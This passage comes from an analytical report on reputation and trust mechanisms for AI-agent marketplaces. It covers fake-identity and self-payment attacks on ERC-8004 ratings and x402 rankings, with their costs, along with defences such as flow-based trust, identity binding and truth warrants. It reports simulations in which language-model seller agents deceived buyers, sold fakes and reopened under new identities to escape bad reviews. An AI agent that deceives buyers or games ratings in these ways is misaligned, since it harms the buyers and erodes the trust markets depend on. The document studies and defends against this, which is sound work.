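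The second method, self-payment, works against marketplaces that rank sellers by sales. Ramji and colleagues analyse a ranking by number of distinct buyers. The seller's owner opens *n* wallets, puts money in each and uses each to buy from the seller. The money returns to the owner, so the only loss is *n* transaction fees, and the seller can rise in the ranking without limit. By Ling and colleagues' figures, the gas for an x402 payment on Base averages about $0.0026, almost the same as for a rating. Ten thousand fake sales would use about $26 of gas, which the facilitator would pay, so the owner would pay only the cost of putting money into the wallets.

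Self-payment is common on x402, though estimates of its extent differ. The data firm Artemis estimates that about half of x402 transactions are artificial, Vaughn reports on the news site Forkast. Ling and colleagues could show that 21.2% of payments on Base were circular. Neither figure measures how often owners paid themselves to improve their rank. They may also have been testing software, chasing rewards for activity or trying to make a new service look busy.

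An owner can also combine the two methods by paying itself and attaching the genuine receipt to a fake rating. A registry that required proof of payment would exclude reviewers who had never paid anyone, but an owner could still get through by paying itself a cent.

### Which scoring rules can resist

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied which reputation systems can withstand fake identities. According to Traupman's summary, they found that any symmetric system is vulnerable in theory. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on the participants' names. Changing the formula therefore does not remove the vulnerability if the system remains symmetric.

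A cheat can fool a symmetric rule, which scores participants only by the pattern of their ratings, by copying the whole market. In a market of ten customers and three sellers, for example, the cheat opens thirteen wallets and has them rate one another exactly as the real participants do. The rule then has to give the copy of the best seller the same score as the original. More elaborate mathematics cannot separate the two groups, because the ratings contain no information about which one is real.

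An asymmetric rule calculates reputation starting from particular participants, such as the buyer or reviewers the buyer already trusts. A cheat who uses fake identities to copy the pattern of ratings among strangers still cannot make the buyer trust those identities. According to Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, Cheng and Friedman proved that certain asymmetric rules are Sybil-proof, and later work has looked for stronger guarantees.

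Asymmetry alone is not enough. Ramji and colleagues describe a rule that starts from a seller the buyer already knows and recommends other sellers that the known seller's customers have used. A cheating seller can exploit this rule by creating fake customers, each of which makes one tiny payment to the known seller and another to the cheating seller. Rules that follow payments through a graph are designed to make the payment to the known seller expensive.

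An average of every rating in ERC-8004 is symmetric, and so is a ranking by number of buyers. The standard also allows a better score, because its summary function requires the reader to list the reviewers whose ratings count. If the furniture importer's agent lists companies that the importer has dealt with for years, the score is asymmetric and fake reviewers can't easily affect it. If the agent lists the thousand most active reviewers instead, the score is symmetric again, and a cheat can get onto the list by rating more often.

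### Who wrote the ratings on ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues examined every registration and rating on three blockchains from the system's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They used a test based on where each wallet got its first money to flag reviewers, then recalculated agents' scores without those reviewers' ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
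| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

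The paper's abstract calls the services in the second row "live", but the classification only required the registration file to declare a service. The share of agents that would respond to a request could be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most registrations had a valid file, but that chain also had nearly all of the 49,187 registrations across the three blockchains that used the same stock description of a trading agent.

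Removing the flagged ratings left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no score. Among agents that kept some ratings, the flagged ones had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Much of this activity therefore doesn't look like a simple attempt to make sellers seem better. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the blockchain's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. An owner promoting its own agents would presumably have given higher scores.

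Ratings on Ethereum fit the usual pattern of inflation better. Nine reviewers with the same funder gave 90 ratings to just three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Where such agents also had ratings from others, the flagged reviewers' ratings raised the median score by 15.9 points.

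### What a shared first funder proves

A new wallet on these blockchains usually needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. The test traces each wallet to the first address that sent it this currency, then to the first address that funded that address, and so on back to a common source. If wallet A was the first to fund wallets B and C, and C was the first to fund D, then B, C and D all belong to A's group. Xiong and colleagues also joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one. They flagged reviewers who shared a source with other reviewers, regardless of the ratings those reviewers gave.

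Unrelated people can easily share a funding source. Thousands of customers who withdraw ether from an exchange receive it from the exchange's wallet. Companies that manage wallets for many users create the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but do not describe removing exchange wallets. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes accidental links more likely.

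On Base, 770 ratings declared a proof of payment, and the first-funder test flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same rate as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared receipt is weak evidence that a rating is genuine, since the registry never checks it. But 668 of the receipts lead to real x402 payments into the escrow contract of a single platform, the Agent Commerce Protocol, so at least 611 of the flagged ratings cite one of these payments. The test would flag these raters whether they were paying themselves through the platform or were separate customers whose wallets the platform or an exchange had funded.

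The test can also miss fakes if an owner funds each wallet from a different exchange account or buys old wallets from other people. Because it excludes contracts as funders, it misses the 80 identical wallets on Base. Xiong and colleagues found those only by tracing the funding contract's transactions back to the person or program that had operated it.

RNWY, a company that scores wallets, uses a narrower rule that requires at least three wallets with the same funder to have rated the same agent, which makes an accidental match less likely. It also flags wallets that rate more than 50 agents in a day or give nearly identical scores across 30 or more reviews. In RNWY's *9 Wallets, 19,792 Flags* (2026), only 11 of 119,799 wallets fell into the lowest trust category. That figure can't be compared with Xiong and colleagues' percentages, because most of the wallets had only registered an agent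 and never reviewed one. But it suggests that a few very active wallets, including one that had left 32,677 reviews on 19,246 agents, account for much of the suspicious activity.

A wallet like that could belong to a monitoring service that automatically checks whether agents respond. Such a service wouldn't intend to deceive anyone, and its ratings could be useful if buyers knew what they measured, but they wouldn't be the opinions of thousands of customers. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of transfer that x402 uses, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but it seems unlikely that many were regular customers of the agents they rated.

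The 90.6% for Base is therefore best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt. The share who set out to deceive could be much lower and cannot be determined from the data. Whatever the reviewers intended, a buyer that averages all the ratings would be treating a small number of sources as many independent ones.

### A used-car market with up to nine fakes

Ledger data cannot show whether fake identities mislead buyers, and Xiong and colleagues did not try to find out whether anyone lost money. Karten and colleagues' simulated used-car market offers some evidence. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language models, traded for 50 rounds. Sellers knew whether a car was poor, fair, good or mint. Buyers saw up to five listings, each with only a description, a price and the seller's rating, and could buy one car or pass. After a purchase, the buyer learned the car's true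 quality and could vote on whether the description had been accurate.

A single deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the twelve sellers. All its identities sold poor cars as better ones. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, and a mint car was worth $50,000. A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new one, which started at 0.8 like any other seller. Buyers couldn't recognise sellers by name, so the rating was their main evidence of past conduct.

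The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers. With three fake sellers, the deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue whichever model was buying. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, and purchases fell from about ten a round to six as buyers declined more listings. Honest sellers lost business partly because buyers became wary of all sellers.

These buyers favored honest sellers. Nine fakes made up three-quarters of the sellers, but each honest seller earned roughly 15 to 27 times as much as each fake. The deceiver still gained from running more identities, and its share at least doubled when the number of fakes tripled. Its income grew less than its share because total trade fell.

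The buyers could have done better by using the ratings. Honest sellers had nearly perfect scores and the fakes averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this gap systematically. Refusing any seller below 0.7 would have excluded most of the fakes, though not those that had just restarted at 0.8. A cut-off of 0.9 would have excluded those too, but also every honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick make newcomers pay dues because of this same difficulty.

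Buyers lost less when their prompt included a warning that some sellers lie, typical prices for each quality level, and an instruction to weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own past purchases. With six fake identities and Gemini buyers, this prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

The experiment had only three runs for each setting, and the deceiver had fewer tools than a real one would. Only buyers who had bought a car could vote, so the deceiver could not rate its own identities or pay itself to build a sales record. Honest and fake sellers' ratings differed because the votes came from real customers. On ERC-8004, a deceiver could close much of that gap for a few cents. A buyer that relied more on ratings, as the better prompt encourages, might then do worse.

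### Does an almost empty registry matter?

A defender of ERC-8004 could reply that these measurements describe a registry that hardly anyone uses yet. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), a separate study of Ethereum, calls adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that 95% of the agents on Ethereum had never received a rating from a client by 9 June. Commenters on that analysis suggested that agents may do much of their coordination off the ledger, and its author acknowledged that Ethereum may not be representative because its fees are high. When few real customers leave ratings, even a few automated reviewers will account for most of them. A percentage based on 76 reviewers, as on BNB Smart Chain, is weak evidence about a market with millions.

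This is a good reason not to project the percentages forward. More customers would bring more honest ratings, and more money would give websites a reason to build better filters. It is a weaker defence of today's ratings, because the problem extends beyond abandoned registrations. Buyers would be most likely to consider rated agents with a valid file and a declared service. On Base, 94.4% of these agents had received flagged ratings, and 78.5% had received only flagged ratings.

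Growth would also make manipulation more rewarding. The market for collectible NFTs was much larger in 2022 than agent commerce is now, and many people judged its trading platforms by volume. Dune's *nft wash trading on ethereum* estimates that traders trading with themselves produced 58% of that year's volume, and more than 80% at the peak in January. A busy market can therefore have mostly artificial statistics, though the comparison applies mainly to rankings by sales, because faking trading volume is easier than fooling a good filter.

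How well a mature registry resists manipulation will depend on the scoring rule its buyers use. Under a plain average, the cost of an attack grows only in proportion to the number of honest ratings. A seller with 10,000 honest ratings that average 80 would need 10,000 fake ratings of 100 to reach 90. At today's median fee on Base, the fake ratings would cost $27. That is too much to spend on an agent that has earned 70 cents, but very little for one that handles $10,000 of customers' money a month.

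## Rating methods that make fake identities costly

A scoring rule that starts from participants the buyer already trusts can also limit how much of that trust reaches a stranger.

### Trust with a limited capacity

Suppose two honest agents, one run by the furniture importer and one by a toy maker, are each willing to risk $10 on a seller that is secretly a deceiver. On a diagram, an arrow labelled 10 runs from each honest agent to the deceiver. The deceiver then opens four more identities and joins them with arrows labelled 1,000. Trust from the honest agents can reach the new identities only through the two original arrows, so the deceiver can take at most $20 in total, however many identities it opens. *AgentValve* uses a similar graph to explain its payment system.

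The two original arrows form a cut, a set of links whose removal separates the honest agents from the deceiver. The maximum flow from one participant to another is the most that can pass between them without exceeding any link's capacity. If the importer's agent also trusts the toy maker's agent for $6, the maximum flow from the importer's agent to the deceiver is $16, with $10 going directly and $6 through the toy maker's agent. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the cut with the least capacity, by a theorem of graph theory.

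The limit's usefulness depends on how accurate the labels are. If both honest agents had carelessly trusted the deceiver for $1,000 each, it could take $2,000. Designers therefore need a source of trust that a deceiver can't easily fake.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, took trust from experience. They studied file-sharing networks in which some computers sent out fake files. Each computer divides one unit of trust among the computers that have sent it good files, and the trust it gives counts for more if its own score is high:

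*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a* *p*ⱼ

Here *t*ⱼ is computer *j*'s score, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of computer *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. The term *p*ⱼ favors a few computers that everyone has reason to trust, such as the network designers' own, and *a* sets how strongly it favors them.

In simulations where 40% of the computers sent fake files and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake when computers chose their sources at random. With EigenTrust the figure was about 10%, and honest computers' mistakes alone would have produced 5%. The head start that EigenTrust gives to pre-trusted computers was essential, because without it the malicious computers greatly raised their scores by vouching for one another.

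EigenTrust also showed that a high score can reinforce itself. In simulations of 20 honest computers that always chose the highest-scoring source, one computer ended up supplying nearly everyone, and it was a different one in each run. The researchers therefore had computers choose sources with probability proportional to their scores, with a 10% chance of trying one whose score was zero. EigenTrust scores are relative, so a buyer can tell which of two sellers ranks higher but not how much money it could safely send to either.

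*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011), which is unrelated to Coinbase's catalogue of the same name, measures trust as an amount of money. The paper cites an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, invented feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. Bazaar links any two accounts that have traded successfully, and the link's capacity is the total value of those trades. Before a new sale, the marketplace checks whether the maximum flow between buyer and seller covers the price, and flags the sale if it doesn't. Someone who controls many accounts can therefore steal no more than those accounts have honestly traded with other people.

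Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of data from eBay's British site. It would have flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of sales that ended well, depending on the category. It would also have flagged about £165,000 of sales that ended in complaints, or 36% of the total. The percentage of good sales flagged probably understates the harm to honest users, because the simulation left out anyone with fewer than five transactions, and newcomers have the least flow. Post and colleagues suggest that newcomers leave a deposit or have friends vouch for them with their own links.

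Bazaar's links have no direction, which leaves a loophole. A deceiver who buys a $500 laptop from an honest seller and rates the sale positively gains a $500 link and keeps the laptop. The deceiver could then steal up to $500 from people whose own links lead to the laptop seller.

### Ranking sellers through shared customers

On x402, the ledger already records who paid whom, so a method based on payments doesn't require anyone to write a rating. Ramji and colleagues built Anduin on this record. It draws buyers on one side of a graph and providers on the other, with a link wherever a buyer has paid a provider. It then looks for new providers along routes of three links:

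buyer → known provider → fellow customer → candidate

Suppose the importer has paid the port-data company $4. A freight broker has paid that company $8 and a weather service $8, and a toy maker has paid each of them $1. The importer has never used the weather service, which is therefore a candidate. Anduin has three ways to score it:

- The plain flow score is the maximum flow from the importer to the weather service. The importer's $4 caps it, so the score is 4.
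- The summed score gives each fellow customer a separate copy of the importer's $4. The broker contributes 4 and the toy maker 1, for a score of 5.
- The amplified score pools the copies, so the broker can use capacity that the toy maker leaves spare. Two copies make a pool of $8, and the score is 8.

A deceiver can create fake customers, but they appear on the importer's list only if they pay a provider the importer already uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that a deceiver that spends *m* dollars on these payments can't score more than *m* by any of the three methods, however many wallets it opens. The proof assumes that the deceiver can create identities and move money among them for only network fees, and that it controls none of the providers the importer already uses.

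To test the scores, the researchers used 90 days of payments up to 21 June 2026 and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers paid an established provider they had never used before. The average buyer had 381 candidates. The researchers also calculated the cheapest way for a deceiver to take first place on all 813 buyers' lists.

| Ranking method | Buyers whose next provider came first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost as a share of the buyers' spending |
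|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers (usage) | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | Almost 0% |
| Number of fellow customers (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Anduin, plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% |

Anduin is about as accurate as collaborative filtering but harder to manipulate. A deceiver could reach the top 25 of the usage ranking for $310. Usage ranking looks secure only because the most popular provider had a very large lead.

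Ramji and colleagues' best-known accuracy figure, 23.6%, comes from a version of the amplified score that uses the logarithm of spending. The 20% attack cost is for the version in the table, which uses spending plus fees. The logarithmic version would probably be easier to manipulate. It gives a single $1,000 payment a weight of ln(1,001), or 6.9. Fifty wallets paying 15 cents each would have a combined weight of 7.0, for a total of $7.50 plus fees.

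The 20% figure is also for an attack on everyone at once. Reaching first place for only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291, or 2.3% of that amount. If buyers chose from the top 25 candidates instead of taking the first, a deceiver could get onto all 813 shortlists for $554.

The assumption about known providers is the easiest to break. A deceiver could become a known provider by selling the importer one honest report for $1. Its fake customers could then pay it instead of an honest company, so the deceiver would get the money back. Each fake customer could add $1 to the amplified score of the deceiver's second service for about 3.4 cents in fees, so a hundred of them would add $100 for $3.40. The plain flow score would stay at $1, but it is much worse at predicting buyers' choices.

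Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose TraceRank, another ranking for x402. It gives some wallets a starting score based on outside evidence, such as a trading record or a social media account, and treats each payment as an endorsement by the payer. In their example, 10,000 new wallets each pay $1 to a spam service, while 50 established traders pay a total of $5,000 to a service that runs background checks. The spam service receives more payments and more money, but TraceRank ranks it last because new wallets have no reputation to pass on.

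Shi and Joo report no experiments, and their formula seems to allow a different attack. A service's score depends on the average reputation of its payers, weighted by the logarithm and recency of their payments, so payments from unknown wallets lower the average. If a service's only customer were reputable and had just paid it $1,000, a rival could spend $10 plus fees to send the service one cent from each of 1,000 new wallets and cut its payment-based score by about 59%.

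### Limiting what a deceiver can take

Anduin makes a high rank expensive, but it doesn't limit what a buyer then spends. AgentValve applies the maximum-flow limit to each payment. An arrow from one agent to another in AgentValve records only the first agent's trust in the second.

Suppose the importer's agent wants to pay a survey firm $5 and trusts it only through a freight broker. A smart contract checks that both arrows on the route have $5 of free capacity, pays the firm and reserves the $5 on each arrow so that no other payment can rely on the same trust. What happens next depends on the importer's feedback:

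- After praise, the contract frees the reservation and adds a direct arrow worth $5 from the importer to the firm.
- After a neutral report, or silence until a deadline, it frees the reservation and adds nothing.
- After a complaint, it permanently removes the $5 from both arrows.

The importer doesn't get its money back in any of these cases, but the method protects honest buyers as a group. At any moment, the total they could lose to a deceiver's identities is no more than the capacity of the cut between them and those identities. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, this possible loss stayed constant, while under two simple scores based on everyone's ratings it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The proof already implies that the loss stays constant under this method, so the tests mainly confirm that the software follows the design.

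The directed arrows close Bazaar's loophole. A deceiver who buys a laptop creates an arrow from itself to the seller, which doesn't help it steal from anyone. But honest sales still build up capacity that a seller can later exploit. A survey firm that sold $1,000 of good work could then steal up to $1,000, so the method limits the gain from abusing a good reputation but doesn't remove it.

The cap also limits only how much capacity is in use at one time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract restores the capacity and the deceiver can use it again. The importer might not discover that a tariff report was wrong until the port sends its bill a month later. *AgentValve* suggests different deadlines for different services, but a longer deadline ties up capacity that honest buyers could be using.

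Malicious buyers can do damage by complaining, because each complaint destroys capacity along the whole route. A malicious buyer can use honest agents' trust only after it has paid honest sellers and praised them. If a route may have at most *H* arrows, the buyer can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar it has paid those sellers. With *H* = 6, a buyer that had paid $10 could destroy no more than $50. A buyer can also do harm without complaining, by repeatedly reserving the same route and staying silent until each deadline.

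Shorter routes reduce the damage but block honest payments. On a trust graph of 1,055 agents, built from real Ethereum transactions, the strictest setting tested allowed a single route of two arrows and admitted 13% of payments. The loosest allowed eight routes of up to ten arrows and admitted 50%. Another 44% would have failed under any setting because there was too little trust between buyer and seller. On larger and denser artificial graphs, the loosest setting admitted nearly all payments. The system might therefore work well in a mature market, but it would turn away about half of the payments in today's market.

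Admitting a payment over the simplest route costs about 4 to 21 cents at Ethereum's prices, or four to 21 times the median x402 payment, and submitting feedback adds about a third. The fee for submitting a rating on Base is about a twentieth of Ethereum's, and at that ratio admission would cost between 0.2 cents and one cent. That is still a lot to add to the price of a one-cent report, but little for a $60 survey.

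### What the new methods reward

In Anduin, an agent gains standing by buying from popular providers. Ramji and colleagues count the money a deceiver spends this way as lost, but the deceiver gets real services for it. If it needed port data anyway, for example, the standing would cost almost nothing extra. A popular provider could also sell standing by secretly refunding its customers. A 90% refund would cut the cost of taking first place on every list from $8,259 to about $826. *AgentValve* acknowledges a similar problem, in which a refund returns a buyer's money without removing the trust that the payment created.

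Honest newcomers have the same incentive as deceivers to buy from themselves. A provider with no customers doesn't appear on anyone's list, and the quickest way for it to get listed is to buy from a popular provider and then from itself, using the same wallet. If this became common, popular providers would in effect collect an entry fee, and the graph would contain more of the self-payments it was meant to make unprofitable.

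AgentValve charges new sellers an explicit entry fee. A seller pays a non-refundable sum and receives the same amount of trust from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the designers assume to be honest. If it pays $10, it can steal $10 and only break even. Like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, the fee falls on honest newcomers too. The system also gives whoever appoints the TrustRoots and sets their budgets considerable power over who can enter the market. EigenTrust's trusted computers and TraceRank's starting scores raise the same issue, because somebody has to decide whom to trust at the start.

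A payment may also reveal little about quality, since an x402 buyer pays before seeing the result. Anduin's test has the same limitation. It counts a prediction as correct if the buyer paid the top-ranked provider next, even if the service was useless. In 51.1% of the buyer–provider pairs, the buyer paid only once. Some of those buyers may have needed the service only once, and others may have been disappointed.

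Repeat business is better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the amplified score ranked the buyer's next provider first for 25.5% of buyers. They left this version out of their cost comparison because faking repeat business takes time as well as money.

Another option is to measure performance directly. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated groups of five to ten agents that repeatedly called one another to look popular. A ranking by usage gave these groups the most weight, while one that also considered competence, speed, cost and risk gave them much less. The simulation supplied a measure of each agent's competence, but in a real market somebody would have to test the agents, which costs too much for most one-cent purchases.

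AgentValve and Bazaar rely on buyers' feedback to distinguish good work from bad. Post and colleagues argue that buyers have reason to be honest, because a false complaint destroys their own links and false praise creates a link to a seller that may cheat them again. This should work for buyers that expect to keep trading, but an agent that makes only one purchase has little reason to be careful with its feedback.

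### Tying each agent to a principal

The methods above let anyone create fake identities but try to make them useless. Another remedy is to verify who is behind each agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. It involves checking the identity of a person or company, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner.

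A buyer could then count principals instead of wallets. The 80 reviewer wallets that one operator ran on Base would count as one reviewer, and a seller with a bad record could not escape it by opening a new wallet. Victims would also have someone to sue, which no graph method provides. Chan and colleagues expect platforms to adopt binding for reasons like these, and cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

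Proposals differ on who should answer for an agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that only an existing person or organisation is practicable today, because AI systems have no legal status. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh also consider making agents legal persons. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that linking agents to humans solves only part of the problem, because agents can copy themselves and split up, making it hard to tell which one caused an accident. It proposes "A-corps", legal entities with rights and duties that would link agents to humans and give agents an incentive to organise themselves into units the law can recognise.

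Binding also requires rules about who may use an identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, cover only specified actions and cannot pass from one agent to another. ERC-8004, by contrast, lets owners sell identities. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that tracing can also fail when several agents share credentials or one agent serves several users.

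An owner could also get around binding by registering several companies, if each company counts as a principal. Binding would still make fakes much more expensive. If registration cost $100, the forty fake reviewers that could lift the data company's rating from 80 to 90 would cost $4,000 instead of about 11 cents. To stop an owner willing to pay that, the registry would have to trace each company to the people who own it.

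The main drawback of binding agents to legal identities is the loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal identity records and that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and suppress new ideas. They therefore don't recommend binding for every use. One compromise is for an intermediary to keep the identity secret unless there is a legal reason to reveal it, as internet providers do with their customers' names. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that confirms an identified legal person is behind an agent without disclosing who.

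That confirmation alone would not stop fake ratings. The registry could truthfully confirm that each of the 80 wallets on Base belonged to an identified person, and a buyer still wouldn't know that they all belonged to the same person. The registry would also have to reveal whether two agents share a principal, or issue only one pseudonym per principal in each market, as Friedman and Resnick proposed.

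Binding would also restrict entry by excluding people who can't prove their identity and agents that keep running on their own earnings after their developers have lost interest. A verified identity would also become worth stealing or renting, especially if it came with a good record.

Finally, a buyer can know who a seller is without knowing whether its work is good. Certificates could add claims about an agent's behaviour, such as how it handles sensitive data, but the certifier may not check them. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. One study they cite found that TRUSTe-certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

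## Whether warrants and penalties stop selling agents from lying

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to explain how dishonest sellers can drive out honest ones. A seller knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but a buyer finds out only after paying, so buyers offer no more than an average car is worth. At that price the owners of sound cars keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls and buyers lower their offers again. In the extreme case, only lemons remain on sale.

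An AI agent that sells data or advice knows more about its quality than buyers do. Ratings are the usual remedy, but sellers can weaken them by using fake reviewers or starting over under a new name. Even a seller with no history can offer a warrant, which is a stake it puts behind one claim and loses if a buyer shows the claim is false.

### What a lie pays

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests warrants in a simulated marketplace called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. Each seller has $18 a round to spend on production. High-quality goods cost $4 to make and low-quality ones $2, and the seller may advertise either as high quality. The platform sets the price at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. Buyers discover the true quality after paying, then give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

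In half of the comparison, sellers can also back a claim of high quality with an $8 warrant. A buyer who receives low-quality goods can challenge the claim for $1 and collect the $8.

| What the seller does | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high, no warrant | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high, loses the warrant | −$2 | $3 |

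A lie without a warrant earns $2 more per item than an honest high-quality sale. The difference is much larger over a round because fakes are cheaper to make. An $18 budget pays for four honest high-quality goods, which earn $16, or nine fakes, which earn $54.

Buyers who expected this would refuse every claim of high quality, and only the $1 trades would survive, as in Akerlof's market. Warrants can prevent that if buyers use them. If buyers challenge a warranted fake with probability *p*, the seller earns 6 − 8*p* dollars from it on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* exceeds one-quarter. A cheated buyer has good reason to challenge, since a challenge costs $1 and returns $8.

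A seller can still lie without offering a warrant, so buyers have to protect themselves by refusing to buy anything advertised as high quality without one. This would be reasonable in TruthMarketTwin, where a warrant costs an honest seller nothing. In a real market, even an honest seller would bear the cost of tying up its money.

### What the selling agents did

Warrants cut the number of fakes sold by about two-thirds, and both sides gained. The figures are averages over five runs of each market.

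| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality goods sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality goods sold | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Most of the improvement came from sellers producing more good products. Buyers gained $709 more with warrants, and the drop in fakes accounts for only $127 of that. Sellers used about 64% of their production budgets in the ratings-only market and 92% in the market with warrants.

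It is less clear why the warrants worked. Each of the 14 remaining fakes earned its seller the full $6, and the totals for both sides equal what the sales alone would bring in, so either no buyer won a challenge or the accounts leave out the forfeited stakes. Buyers also bought every item on offer in both markets, so a seller could have left its fakes unwarranted and earned $6 on each, as before. Since the payoff from lying had barely changed, the description of the penalty in the sellers' instructions probably had more effect than any money they lost.

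The same buying habits made ratings almost useless as a deterrent, since a seller with many complaints still sold everything it made. A seller that cared only about profit would have sold only fakes from the first round. GPT-4o was much more honest than that in both markets, although its instructions made total profit its only objective.

The study also asked sellers in a ratings-only market about their plans. In every round, each seller answered a set of two-option questions that did not enter its memory. All of them said they would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. In 63.4% of answers, sellers said they would return under a new identity to escape bad reviews, and in 43.4% they said they would exploit the opening rounds, when buyers could not see their history.

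These answers are weak evidence of what the sellers would do unprompted, because the questions suggested the exploit. The premise of the question about identities was that the seller's own fraud had already ruined its ratings. Sellers did take new identities, 10.6 times per run. But not all of them carried out their plan for the last round. Each seller could see which round was the last, yet in the comparison's ratings-only market they still made an average of at least 13 high-quality goods in every round, including the last. Low-quality output peaked at 48.2 items in round one and stayed between 10 and 13 afterwards.

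In the runs that included the questions, sellers listed 131.6 fakes on average, nearly three times as many as in the ratings-only runs. Five runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and all the results come from GPT-4o, which is several generations old.

The study then posted alarming news in the sellers' message channel to see whether warrants would hold up under financial pressure.

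| News posted to sellers | Fakes, ratings only | Fakes, with warrants |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Loan payments are due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants made little difference after the news of a price war. The paper attributes this to price wars squeezing profit margins and so making honesty less attractive, but the platform still fixed every price, so no margin changed. The sellers only read that competitors had become cheaper. With standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.8, the difference between 9.8 and 8.0 is almost no evidence of how warrants would perform in a real price war. Oddly, fakes were also rarer under pressure than in the original ratings-only market, possibly because sellers could exchange messages in the pressure runs but not in the original ones.

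### Warrants with human buyers

People can be more careful buyers than GPT-4o, which bought everything. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales, in which selling agents deceived buyers and staked claims limited the deception. The warrant in TruthMarketTwin comes from this work, and the result serves as its human benchmark to reproduce.

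It is unclear how much the experiment reveals about AI sellers. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same team, describes an experiment with the same number of participants and 5,208 rounds. Its sellers were seven scripted programs. One always cheated, another was always honest and offered warrants, and a third, the "politician", sold good products for two rounds and then cheated until it made a sale. If the two papers describe the same experiment, the results show how people respond to warrants, but not whether warrants deter a language model from lying.

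The human buyers favored warranted products. Each buyer could buy up to three of seven products per round, at $10 each or $12 with a warrant. After adjusting for ratings, a warranted product sold 0.31 more units per round than an unwarranted one in the same market. Part of this difference came at the expense of other sellers, because unwarranted products sold 0.19 fewer units than similar products in a market without warrants, so the net advantage was about 0.12 units. Warranted products also made their first sale about three rounds sooner than unwarranted ones, which supports the idea that a warrant can substitute for a missing reputation.

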